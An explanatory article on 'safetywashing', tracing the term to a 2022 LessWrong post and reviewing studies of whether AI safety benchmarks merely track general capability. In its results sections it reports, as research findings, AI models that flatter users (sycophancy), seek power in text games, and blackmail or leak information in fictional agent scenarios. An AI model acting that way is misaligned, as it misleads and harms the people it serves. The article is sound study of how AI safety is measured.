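# Safetywashing: whether safety branding and benchmarks mask progress in AI capabilities

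## What is safetywashing, and where did the idea come from?

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting something as a contribution to AI safety when it mainly makes AI more capable, or does less for safety than its presentation implies. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", the environmental movement's term for companies making themselves look greener than they are. Critics have applied it to companies and research programmes and, since Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea statistically in 2024, to the standard tests developers use to report how safe their models are. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and much of the early discussion was about people who safetywashed in good faith.

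### Capability and safety

The charge of safetywashing depends on distinguishing work on safety from work on capability, which is harder than it sounds. General capability is what a model can do across many tasks, including recalling facts, reasoning and doing mathematics. A safety benchmark is a standard test designed to measure how safe a model is in some respect, such as how often it repeats falsehoods or helps with dangerous requests. General capability and safety scores could in principle change independently, but many improvements affect both.

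Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a larger and better body of medical text. The chatbot then answers more questions correctly, which makes it more useful. It also does better on a test that counts false medical advice as a safety failure. That gain is real, since fewer people get bad advice. But the developer would have done the same training anyway to sell a better product, and the training may also have given the chatbot more information about poisons.

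Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. In a hypothetical example, an old model scores 60 out of 100 on a safety benchmark, which is typical for models of its capability, and its successor scores 75. If other models as capable as the successor typically score 73, then capability accounts for 13 of the 15 points, and the developer can claim two points of differential progress.

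The distinction matters most to people who fear that AI will become powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the essay *What just happened?* describes their community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". Under that plan, work that speeds up both equally doesn't help. The essay also argues that the distinction between the two kinds of research has now lost most of its meaning. If that is right, many accusations of safetywashing would be harder to state, though no less serious.

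### Scholl's post

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) is a short post published on 1 July on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. It opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present it as proof of the company's care for the environment. He says in a footnote that these figures seem to come from a book unfriendly to Chevron and might be misleading, but that he had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

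Scholl's other example was the hotel sign that asks guests not to have their towels washed. He guessed that these signs help the environment slightly on balance, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. The signs are still suspect because hotels have another motive, and might worry less about wasted water if utilities were cheaper. Likewise, Chevron might worry less about the El Segundo Blue butterfly if environmental regulation cost it less. The implied test is how much of the concern would remain without the convenient motive. That test is hard to run on a real company, but it explains how Scholl could grant both the benefit and the sincerity and still use the word.

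He then turned to alignment, which was attracting more money, attention and people each year. He predicted that as the field grew, more people would have reason to portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they were. This is an argument from incentives, and it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Scholl gave one example, a company he did not name that had recently launched to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to use every API in the world. (An API is an interface through which one program can give instructions to another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company believed the work would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences, and because people often want AI systems to act in the physical world more easily,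 which access to all the APIs would help them do. The argument about feedback has some merit, although any product that learns from its customers collects such data. The argument about acting in the world only describes greater capability.

Scholl guessed that the project would make it harder to keep advanced AI safe, but he admitted that he had spoken to nobody at the company, knew its plans only from its website and might be missing something. The case therefore shows a slogan and a weak argument for it, but gives no evidence of how the company spent its money or ran its research.

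One commenter, jimrandomh, had trouble imagining that a smart person would fall for the API argument on its merits. The commenter thought such claims would persuade politicians and the public, and would help some capabilities researchers justify their work to themselves. The claims could also signal membership in the safety camp without being convincing, and few people have time to examine the statements of second- and third-tier AI companies closely.

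### An older word

Scholl proposed the term on LessWrong, but he was probably not the first to use it. A commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google before writing and had not found much. Both accounts could be true, since casual messages are hard to find with a search engine. But the earlier date is only approximate because it rests on one person's memory of informal talk.

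A word could plausibly be familiar in AI ethics but new to people in AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts an admission by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He then learned that the two communities despised each other.

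AI ethics also had a closely related term, "ethics washing". *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post, quotes a Forbes article that describes it as lip service or window dressing, where an organisation professes ethical principles but fails to follow them, or even works against them. The article sorts offenders into the ignorant, the well-meaning who let their standards slip, those who spin the truth, and brazen liars.

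*Beware safety-washing* appeared on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its author had finished a draft before noticing Scholl's post, which suggests that the word comes readily to anyone who knows "greenwashing" and watches AI companies. The term also caught on, and in LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, one reviewer reported using it at least once every week or two in the past year.

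### What harm it does

Scholl said little about why the behaviour matters. *Beware safety-washing* lists four harms that it describes as common to greenwashing, misleading animal-welfare labels and safetywashing. The first is confusion, as terms lose their meaning and people who want to help the climate end up reusing towels. The second is accidental harm, when people work for or give money to a company whose effects they would oppose if they understood them. The third is false security, which leads people to prepare less for trouble than they should. The fourth is that companies lose an incentive to improve, because a firm that can win approval with a label gains nothing further by paying for the change the label describes.

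The author said the post was not based on careful study, and its list relies on analogy. The closest thing to data in the post is a survey by the marketing firm C.O.nxt, which found that claims about animal welfare and "natural" production on packages of meat, dairy and eggs made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. The survey supports the point about incentives for groceries, but it doesn't show whether the customers, recruits and regulators of AI companies respond in the same way.

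In a comment on Scholl's post, MathiasKB gave a first-hand account of this kind of confusion, describing how they left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament. Looking back, they thought they had been aiming for something that looked like a contribution to AI safety, with only a strained theory of how the work would lead to safe AI. Most of the people they met in AI policy seemed to be making similar mistakes. Scholl replied that he had the same worry. He sensed that people often conclude that capabilities work will somehow help with safety just because an organisation's leaders talk about safety, even when it gets a small fraction of the organisation's resources.

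MathiasKB compared such efforts to bans on plastic straws. TW123, a commenter who worked for Hendrycks, objected that anyone can calculate that straws are a tiny part of the environmental problem, but no similar calculation justifies dismissing AI policy.

### Where the analogy with greenwashing gives out

A reader of *Beware safety-washing* made a more general version of that objection. The reader argued that because nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong, whereas anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how a farm treats its animals. The reader feared that the word would be used to attack people with a different view of what safety requires.

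The disagreement was about one tactic the post describes, talking about "safety" while meaning other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias and hatefulness. The reader gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy and works on the dangers of existing systems instead. That researcher, the reader argued, is making AI safer and may surely say so. The post's author accepted the worry about bludgeons, but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the reader supposed. The author also distinguished removing sexist output as practice for controlling more dangerous systems from removing it because the public is worried about "safety" and the harder problem looks too hard, and said the confusion arises in the second case.

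In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, about what a safe AI system is. They start from safety engineering, where a dominant definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in discussions of AI, the concept has expanded to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say that their models have become safer when one has reduced insults and the other has made it harder to get help with a weapon. Even the narrow engineering definition depends on a judgement about which risks are acceptable.

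The analogy with greenwashing explains the motive for safetywashing well, since claims are easier to make than changes and audiences reward claims. It is a poor guide to proving the accusation, though. Someone who accuses a company of greenwashing can often point to a measurable quantity, while someone who alleges safetywashing must first specify the harm, the use of the system, and the basis for comparison. Otherwise the accusation may reflect only a disagreement about priorities. Outsiders can check a company's claim once the company has said which harm it means. For example, if it claims to be reducing the risk of extinction and offers a profanity filter as evidence, the evidence does not support the claim.

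Several people commenting on Scholl's post wanted to force that kind of precision. Andrew Critch urged people to say "existential safety" when they meant humanity's survival. Hendrycks pointed to X-Risk Sheets, a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper that they say reduces existential risk from AI, so that they have to explain their reasoning and show that they are not merely advancing capabilities. A commenter called Bird Concept expected the sheets to have the opposite effect, and compared them to the safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology classes, where most students ran their studies as they pleased and then bent their answers to fit just before the deadline. The commenter argued that researchers can connect almost any AI paper to reducing risk if they reason abstractly enough, and that those with nothing to say about safety would now feel pressure to say something.

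TW123 defended the sheets by arguing that critics can at least examine a written argument that stays the same, while what researchers tell funders in conversation can change depending on the listener. TW123 also saw a clear trend of people passing off papers mostly about capabilities as safety work. Nobody in the exchange had data on what the sheets did in practice.

### Two claims under one word

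Benchmark scores can also mislead, even though they replace a questionnaire's written answers with numbers, so "safetywashing" has acquired a second sense. Scholl used the word for companies or projects that misdescribe themselves. In 2024, Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues took up the second sense, in which people read a test score as a sign of a model's safety when it mostly reflects general capability.

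To support the claim that an organisation exaggerates its commitment to safety, a critic compares what it says with what it does, such as how much it spends on safety research and whether its safety staff can delay a release. To support the claim that a safety benchmark is misleading, a researcher examines the test itself and the scores of many models. Either claim can be true without the other, since a company that exaggerates its commitment may still publish results from a sound test, and an honest company may accurately report a score from a poor one.

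Neither claim requires anyone to lie. The hotel manager may care about rivers, and the trainee in the European Parliament had given up a good salary. With tests, everyone involved can be acting in good faith. For example, a researcher who wants to measure honesty writes questions about common misconceptions. Models that know more answer more of them correctly, a developer accurately reports the higher score, and readers conclude that the models have become more honest, even though the test didn't show that.

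A commenter named Valentine traced both greenwashing and safetywashing to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The law applies even better to benchmarks than to greenwashing projects such as butterfly preserves. A laboratory that earns praise for a rising safety score has a reason to raise it in the easiest way available, and if general capability lifts the score, the easiest way is to keep improving general capability, as the laboratory was already doing.

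## How did researchers test whether safety benchmarks track capability?

Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues presented their test at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They reasoned that if a safety benchmark mostly reflects general capability, it should rank models in roughly the same order as ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They ran dozens of language models on both kinds of test and compared the rankings. The models were those available in mid-2024, from Meta's Llama 3 70B down to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and developers have since released far stronger ones.

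### One number for capability

The researchers first made a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. The benchmarks included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (school-level word problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and Winogrande (puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to).

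A five-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another, so Ren and colleagues standardised the scores on each benchmark. They subtracted the benchmark's average from every score and divided the result by the benchmark's standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

They then reduced each row to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between rows. If B is the standardised table and PC₁ is the list of 12 weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, the sum of the model's 12 standardised results, each multiplied by its weight. One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary of the work, described the score as a weighted average that favours benchmarks that separate models better, and suspected that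 a plain average would give very similar results. Since every standardised column varies equally, the extra weight goes to the benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the others.

For the 26 chat models, this one component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table. For 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to act as assistants, it accounted for 78.3%. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between the models. More recent data show much the same pattern. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component seem to be good at acting as agents and bad at vision and mathematics.

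The scores are relative to the set of models, with zero as the average. The chat models ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen. All of them had openly available weights, because closed models didn't work with some of the testing software. When the team added OpenAI's GPT-4o in a side analysis, it scored clearly higher than every open model.

### Comparing two rankings

Next, the researchers ran the same models on each safety benchmark. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer, for example by counting the share of attacks that failed instead of the share that succeeded. A benchmark's capabilities correlation is the Spearman rank correlation between the models' safety and capabilities scores. It measures how closely the two scores agree in ranking the models.

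A small example shows the arithmetic. The capabilities scores here are real, but the safety scores are invented.

| Model | Capabilities score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 78 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.10 | 3 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 64 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
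| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n models and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). The squared differences add up to 4, so the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation. Identical rankings would give 100% and fully reversed ones −100%. A figure near zero means that a model's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the other.

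The correlation depends only on the order of the models' scores. The smallest Qwen model's score could fall from 41 to 5 without changing it, and a benchmark on which every model scored between 50.1 and 50.5 could still correlate perfectly with capability. A gain of 0.4 points is too small to advertise as a breakthrough, so Ren and colleagues regarded a benchmark as usable for safetywashing when its scores both followed capability closely and rose steeply with it. They reported the correlation throughout but the steepness only occasionally. When a reader of the online summary asked about this, a co-author agreed that the spread of scores across models would have been more natural to discuss.

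The team also tested whether safety scores correlate with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Where no public figure existed, they estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which gives about 8.4 × 10²² operations for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Developers can buy compute, so if a safety score closely follows it, they can expect to raise the score just by spending more. But compute and the capabilities score correlate at 96.5% among base models, and about as strongly among chat models, so this test is mostly a check on the one that used the capabilities score.

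### How high is high?

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cited the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, which have a correlation of 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a similar figure, a median of 73%, for a newer collection of 17 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. They gave no exact cutoff for "high", but they called one benchmark's correlation of 62.1% high and another's of 57.8% moderate.

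The 67.5% is a slightly awkward point of comparison because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while the capabilities score combines 12 of them. A closer comparison is how well each of the 12 tracks the combined score, which among chat models ranges from 61.5% for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 89.7% for MedQA, with GSM8K at 80.7%. A safety benchmark at 80% therefore tracks the capabilities score about as closely as some of the tests included in it.

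All these figures are approximate because they come from only 26 models. By the usual formula, an observed correlation of 80% is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 91%, and an observed correlation of 30% with a true value from about −10% to 62%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 chat models were Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes and so were hardly independent. The gap between the highest and lowest correlations is much too large to be noise, but small differences between benchmarks mean little.

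### The results

The main results for chat models are below. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
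| ANLI | Judging what follows from a text, on examples that fooled older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, with a language model as judge | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models' answers people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
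| Discrim-Eval | Treating age, sex and racial groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
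| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Seven of the 13 rows are high, which fits the team's summary that "around half" of the benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. The proportion depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA and QuALITY test whether models can answer difficult questions, so more capable models would be expected to do better on them. Ren and colleagues included them because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. The results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are more informative, because people cite those scores as evidence about a model's morals or honesty.

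WMDP has a strongly negative correlation with capability, almost by construction. It tests dangerous knowledge and inverts the score, so a model that knows more about everything will look less safe. The sycophancy result was harder to foresee. More capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and base models showed nearly the same trend (−65.6%). Developers can't pass off greater capability as safety on a test like that, because it makes the score worse. The paper therefore describes MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% as "low" even though the relationship is fairly strong. Scores on MACHIAVELLI also varied little between models.

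Benchmarks on the same topic often differed widely in how strongly they correlated with capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, which takes knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI records what a model does in a game. In adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems hold up against inputs designed to make them fail, ANLI had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. For image classifiers, accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated at 97.9% with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, calculated changes to an image correlated at −41.8%.

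Ren and colleagues used this split to argue that reasoning from first principles is a poor guide to what counts as safety research. They cite the argument that resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer, so robustness must be separate from intelligence. They also cite the opposing argument that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial tricks, so greater intelligence will take care of robustness. Both sound reasonable, but nobody could have used either to predict which robustness benchmarks would track capability.

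The paper says that its findings don't change markedly for base models, which is fair for most of the high correlations. The jailbreak tests are an exception, with correlations of −61.5% to −79.2% among base models, about twice as strong as among chat models. This is probably because base models haven't been trained to refuse requests, so the ones that understand a harmful request best are also best at carrying it out.

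The correlation with capability also depends on how a benchmark is scored. In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers. When those answers are scored only on whether they are true, the correlation is 32.8% for chat models, but a model can score well by replying that it has no comment. When the score also accounts for how often the answers are informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%.

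### Calibration, and why the metric matters

The clearest example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful for safety because people need to know when to distrust a system. It seems quite separate from knowing a lot, since a forecaster in a climate that is hard to predict can often be wrong and still be well calibrated.

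Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They correlated each measure with the models' accuracy on MMLU instead of with their general capabilities score. Both measures are errors, so they reversed them so that higher meant better. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

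In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is better, at 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

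The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence, the parts are:

- calibration error: the average of (p − c)²
- refinement: the average of p × (1 − p)

Both imaginary models have zero calibration error, so their Brier scores consist entirely of refinement, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Refinement shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence becomes better calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.10. Although it is overconfident, it scores much better than the perfectly calibrated 60% model.

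RMS calibration error is the square root of the Brier score's calibration part, so it leaves out refinement. Ren and colleagues accepted that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change, but called it highly misleading for comparisons across models. In practice, RMS error still correlated somewhat with accuracy, at 38.6% and 47.9% on two other question sets. The second figure is above the paper's own threshold for "low". After the team rescaled the models' confidence with temperature tuning, a standard correction, the correlations on all three sets fell to between −8.2% and 31.0%.

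### Newer models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with later models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, but compared benchmarks in pairs instead of against one capabilities score. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with those on other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, as it was for WMDP.

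Such a correlation can depend heavily on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Among 20 models from 2024 and 2025, a score that gives equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones correlated with MMLU at 0.71. The share of harmless records correctly cleared correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. Among the first nine models tested, that share had correlated at 0.85, which would have suggested that it was nearly a pure measure of capability.

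### What the authors recommended

Ren and colleagues' first recommendation was that anyone who introduces a safety evaluation should report its capabilities correlation. Some researchers now do this. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose harmful actions when working as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. It uses Pearson's correlation, which compares scores rather than ranks, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with those of Ren and colleagues.

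The paper's second recommendation is to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. For example, if a truthfulness test mixes accuracy, honesty and calibration, the online summary says researchers should build one that measures honesty or calibration alone. The paper prefers this to rules about how people should use a test, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, because people tend to stop following such rules. Early work on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. The advice applies to benchmarks on which researchers try to improve their scores. The summary excludes diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability.

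The third recommendation was that developers should not claim a model is safer unless they have made differential progress, and should not offer scores from benchmarks that correlate highly with capability as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues added that the correlations should be rechecked regularly, since new training methods can change which safety scores rise with capability.

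## Does a high correlation mean that a benchmark does not measure safety?

A high correlation with capabilities does not by itself mean that a benchmark fails to measure safety. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a benchmark with a high correlation "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes", but the correlation could have other causes. Knowing more may make a model safer, in which case more knowledgeable models would score higher on a sound safety test. The companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training.

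### Models that improve in two ways at once

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, shash42, suspected that the correlations result from how AI has developed and are little evidence about the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have presumably had more safety research to draw on. Safety scores would then rise with capability even if capability did not improve safety. A change in practice could also reverse a correlation. WMDP, for example, tests for knowledge useful for weapons. If developers start removing that knowledge from their best models, WMDP will begin to correlate positively with capability, even with the same questions. The commenter added that researchers could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with safety training.

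Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the correlations don't show causation. They depend on which models and capability benchmarks the researchers choose, and Khoja did not expect them all to hold for stronger models or new safety techniques. Khoja defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. Khoja thought the method made most sense for comparing models trained in the same way, or even models from the same family.

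Base models have had no safety training, so they provide a partial test of whether that training explains why TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability. The correlation was 69.7% among base models and 81.2% among chat models, so safety training is unlikely to be the main cause.

The objection is stronger for tests of behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios, then compared models from the same company. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones tended to behave better (a correlation of 0.59). Among Mistral's four, the more capable ones always behaved worse (−1.00), and the average across six companies was −0.14. Four to eight models per company is a very small sample, but some differences between companies were large. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in only 19% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini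 in 99%, although the two had similar scores for knowledge. Knowledge can't explain most of that gap, and the companies' training choices are an obvious candidate.

### Steepness and chance

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested measuring steepness alone, since the slope already reflects the correlation. The slope of the best-fitting line is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety scores and divided by that of the capabilities scores. Suppose two safety benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.8 with capabilities, but models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and half a point on the other. A model one standard deviation more capable would be expected to score 12 points higher on the first and 0.4 points higher on the second.

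Khoja replied that if models of very different capability get nearly the same score, a method aimed at safety will usually raise scores much more than scale does, so the two effects are hard to confuse. Khoja also noted that scores can bunch together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. For example, a test so hard that every model fails it would also have a flat slope.

Chance is a bigger problem for correlations in the middle of the range. Discrim-Eval, the test of equal treatment, had a correlation of 33.2%, which the team counted as low. With 26 models, Fisher's method gives a rough 95% interval from −6% to 64%. The method converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), here 0.345, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3), here 0.209. It then goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converts back. The true correlation could be zero, or higher than the 62.1% that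 the team called high for Chatbot Arena.

The true interval is wider because so many of the 26 models are Qwen models, which are not independent of each other. If the 26 provided only as much information as 15 independent models, the interval would run from −22% to 72%. Desai and colleagues allowed for this in their own study by resampling whole families of models when they calculated intervals.

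A correlation across a small sample of models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge, scored by the share of harmless records that a model clears, with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Across seven models the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. Across 18 models it was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result for all 18 wasn't stable either, since leaving out one company's models changed it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the company.

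### What the correlation leaves out

A larger sample would not settle whether a benchmark measures the property it is said to measure, which researchers call construct validity. Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues worried about the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do. But a real safety property can also improve with capability, and a test of it should then correlate highly with capability.

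R-Judge illustrates both possibilities. Its official score is F1, which combines how many of the unsafe records a model catches (recall) with how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are right (precision). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the total. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Other ways of scoring the same answers have different faults:

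| Score | Correlation with MMLU | Always answering "unsafe" | Always answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Specificity (share of harmless records cleared) | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy (average for the two kinds of record) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of these scores, specificity has the lowest correlation with capability, but a program that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy correlates strongly with MMLU, as one would expect if recognising danger takes knowledge. It is still the better measure, because a program that always or never raises an alarm scores no better than chance on it.

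Researchers can find out what a benchmark measures by comparing it with other tests of the same property. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give enough information to answer and some that don't. The answerable questions largely test reading comprehension, and their correlation with capability was 76.8% in the 2024 study, compared with −37.3% for the others. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other tests of bias. This is better evidence that a test is mislabelled than a high capabilities correlation alone, though tests of bias often agree poorly with one another, partly because their designers define bias differently.

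A benchmark can also fail to measure safety for reasons unrelated to capability. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined MSSBench, which pairs a request with a photograph that makes it safe or dangerous. In one example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either while looking down on a rail yard or while standing on the track. The safe pictures came from a standard collection and the unsafe ones from the web, and the unsafe ones were usually larger. A rule that labelled every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. On 88 pairs matched for size, the rule did no better than chance.

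The models themselves were probably not using the shortcut, since putting every picture in a frame of the same size barely changed the results of the two best open models. But those models showed another gap between their scores and their behaviour. LFM2.5-VL-3B rated the dangerous picture as riskier in 92.7% of 150 pairs, but when it answered users' requests, it warned of a risk in 24.7% of the dangerous scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones. A test of whether a model can recognise a hazard may therefore be a poor guide to whether it will mention one, although both models tested this way were small and larger ones may do better.

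Such gaps are easy to create because most benchmarks measure safety indirectly. Designers turn an idea such as "harm" into a set of prompts, then turn the models' answers into a number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% tested only single exchanges, while 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. They also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

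### When capability lowers the score

Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues classed WMDP as not prone to safetywashing, because greater capability lowers the score. But a strong negative correlation also means that the score depends on capability, so comparing two ordinary models on WMDP mainly shows which one knows less. For this reason, Desai and colleagues ignored the sign of each correlation when they checked whether a benchmark belonged with a different group of tests.

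AgentHarm has a related weakness. A model's safety score falls as it completes more of each harmful task, so a model that tries and fails is scored as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller of the 18 models, had the top score, 0.89. But incompetence can't fully explain the scores. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, and 0.67 when they used refusals instead of task completion. The 0.72 estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and AgentHarm overlaps with the jailbreak test because both measure compliance with harmful requests.

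Whether a high correlation with capability is a flaw depends on how the benchmark is used. It is not a flaw in a diagnostic benchmark, the kind that the online summary excluded. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon, for example, should give more capable models higher scores. Some benchmarks have both kinds of use. A team can use WMDP to measure its progress in removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but an evaluator can also use it to detect that knowledge, and then has no reason to want the score to be independent of capability.

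### Should safety researchers leave these problems to scale?

Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling up models won't fix. They started from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods that don't. In their view, capability rises with compute, and developers will keep buying more. If a benchmark captures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, that property should therefore improve anyway. The online summary adds that there may be little computing power for safety work if AI begins to speed up its own development, so researchers shouldn't waste it on making models more intelligent.

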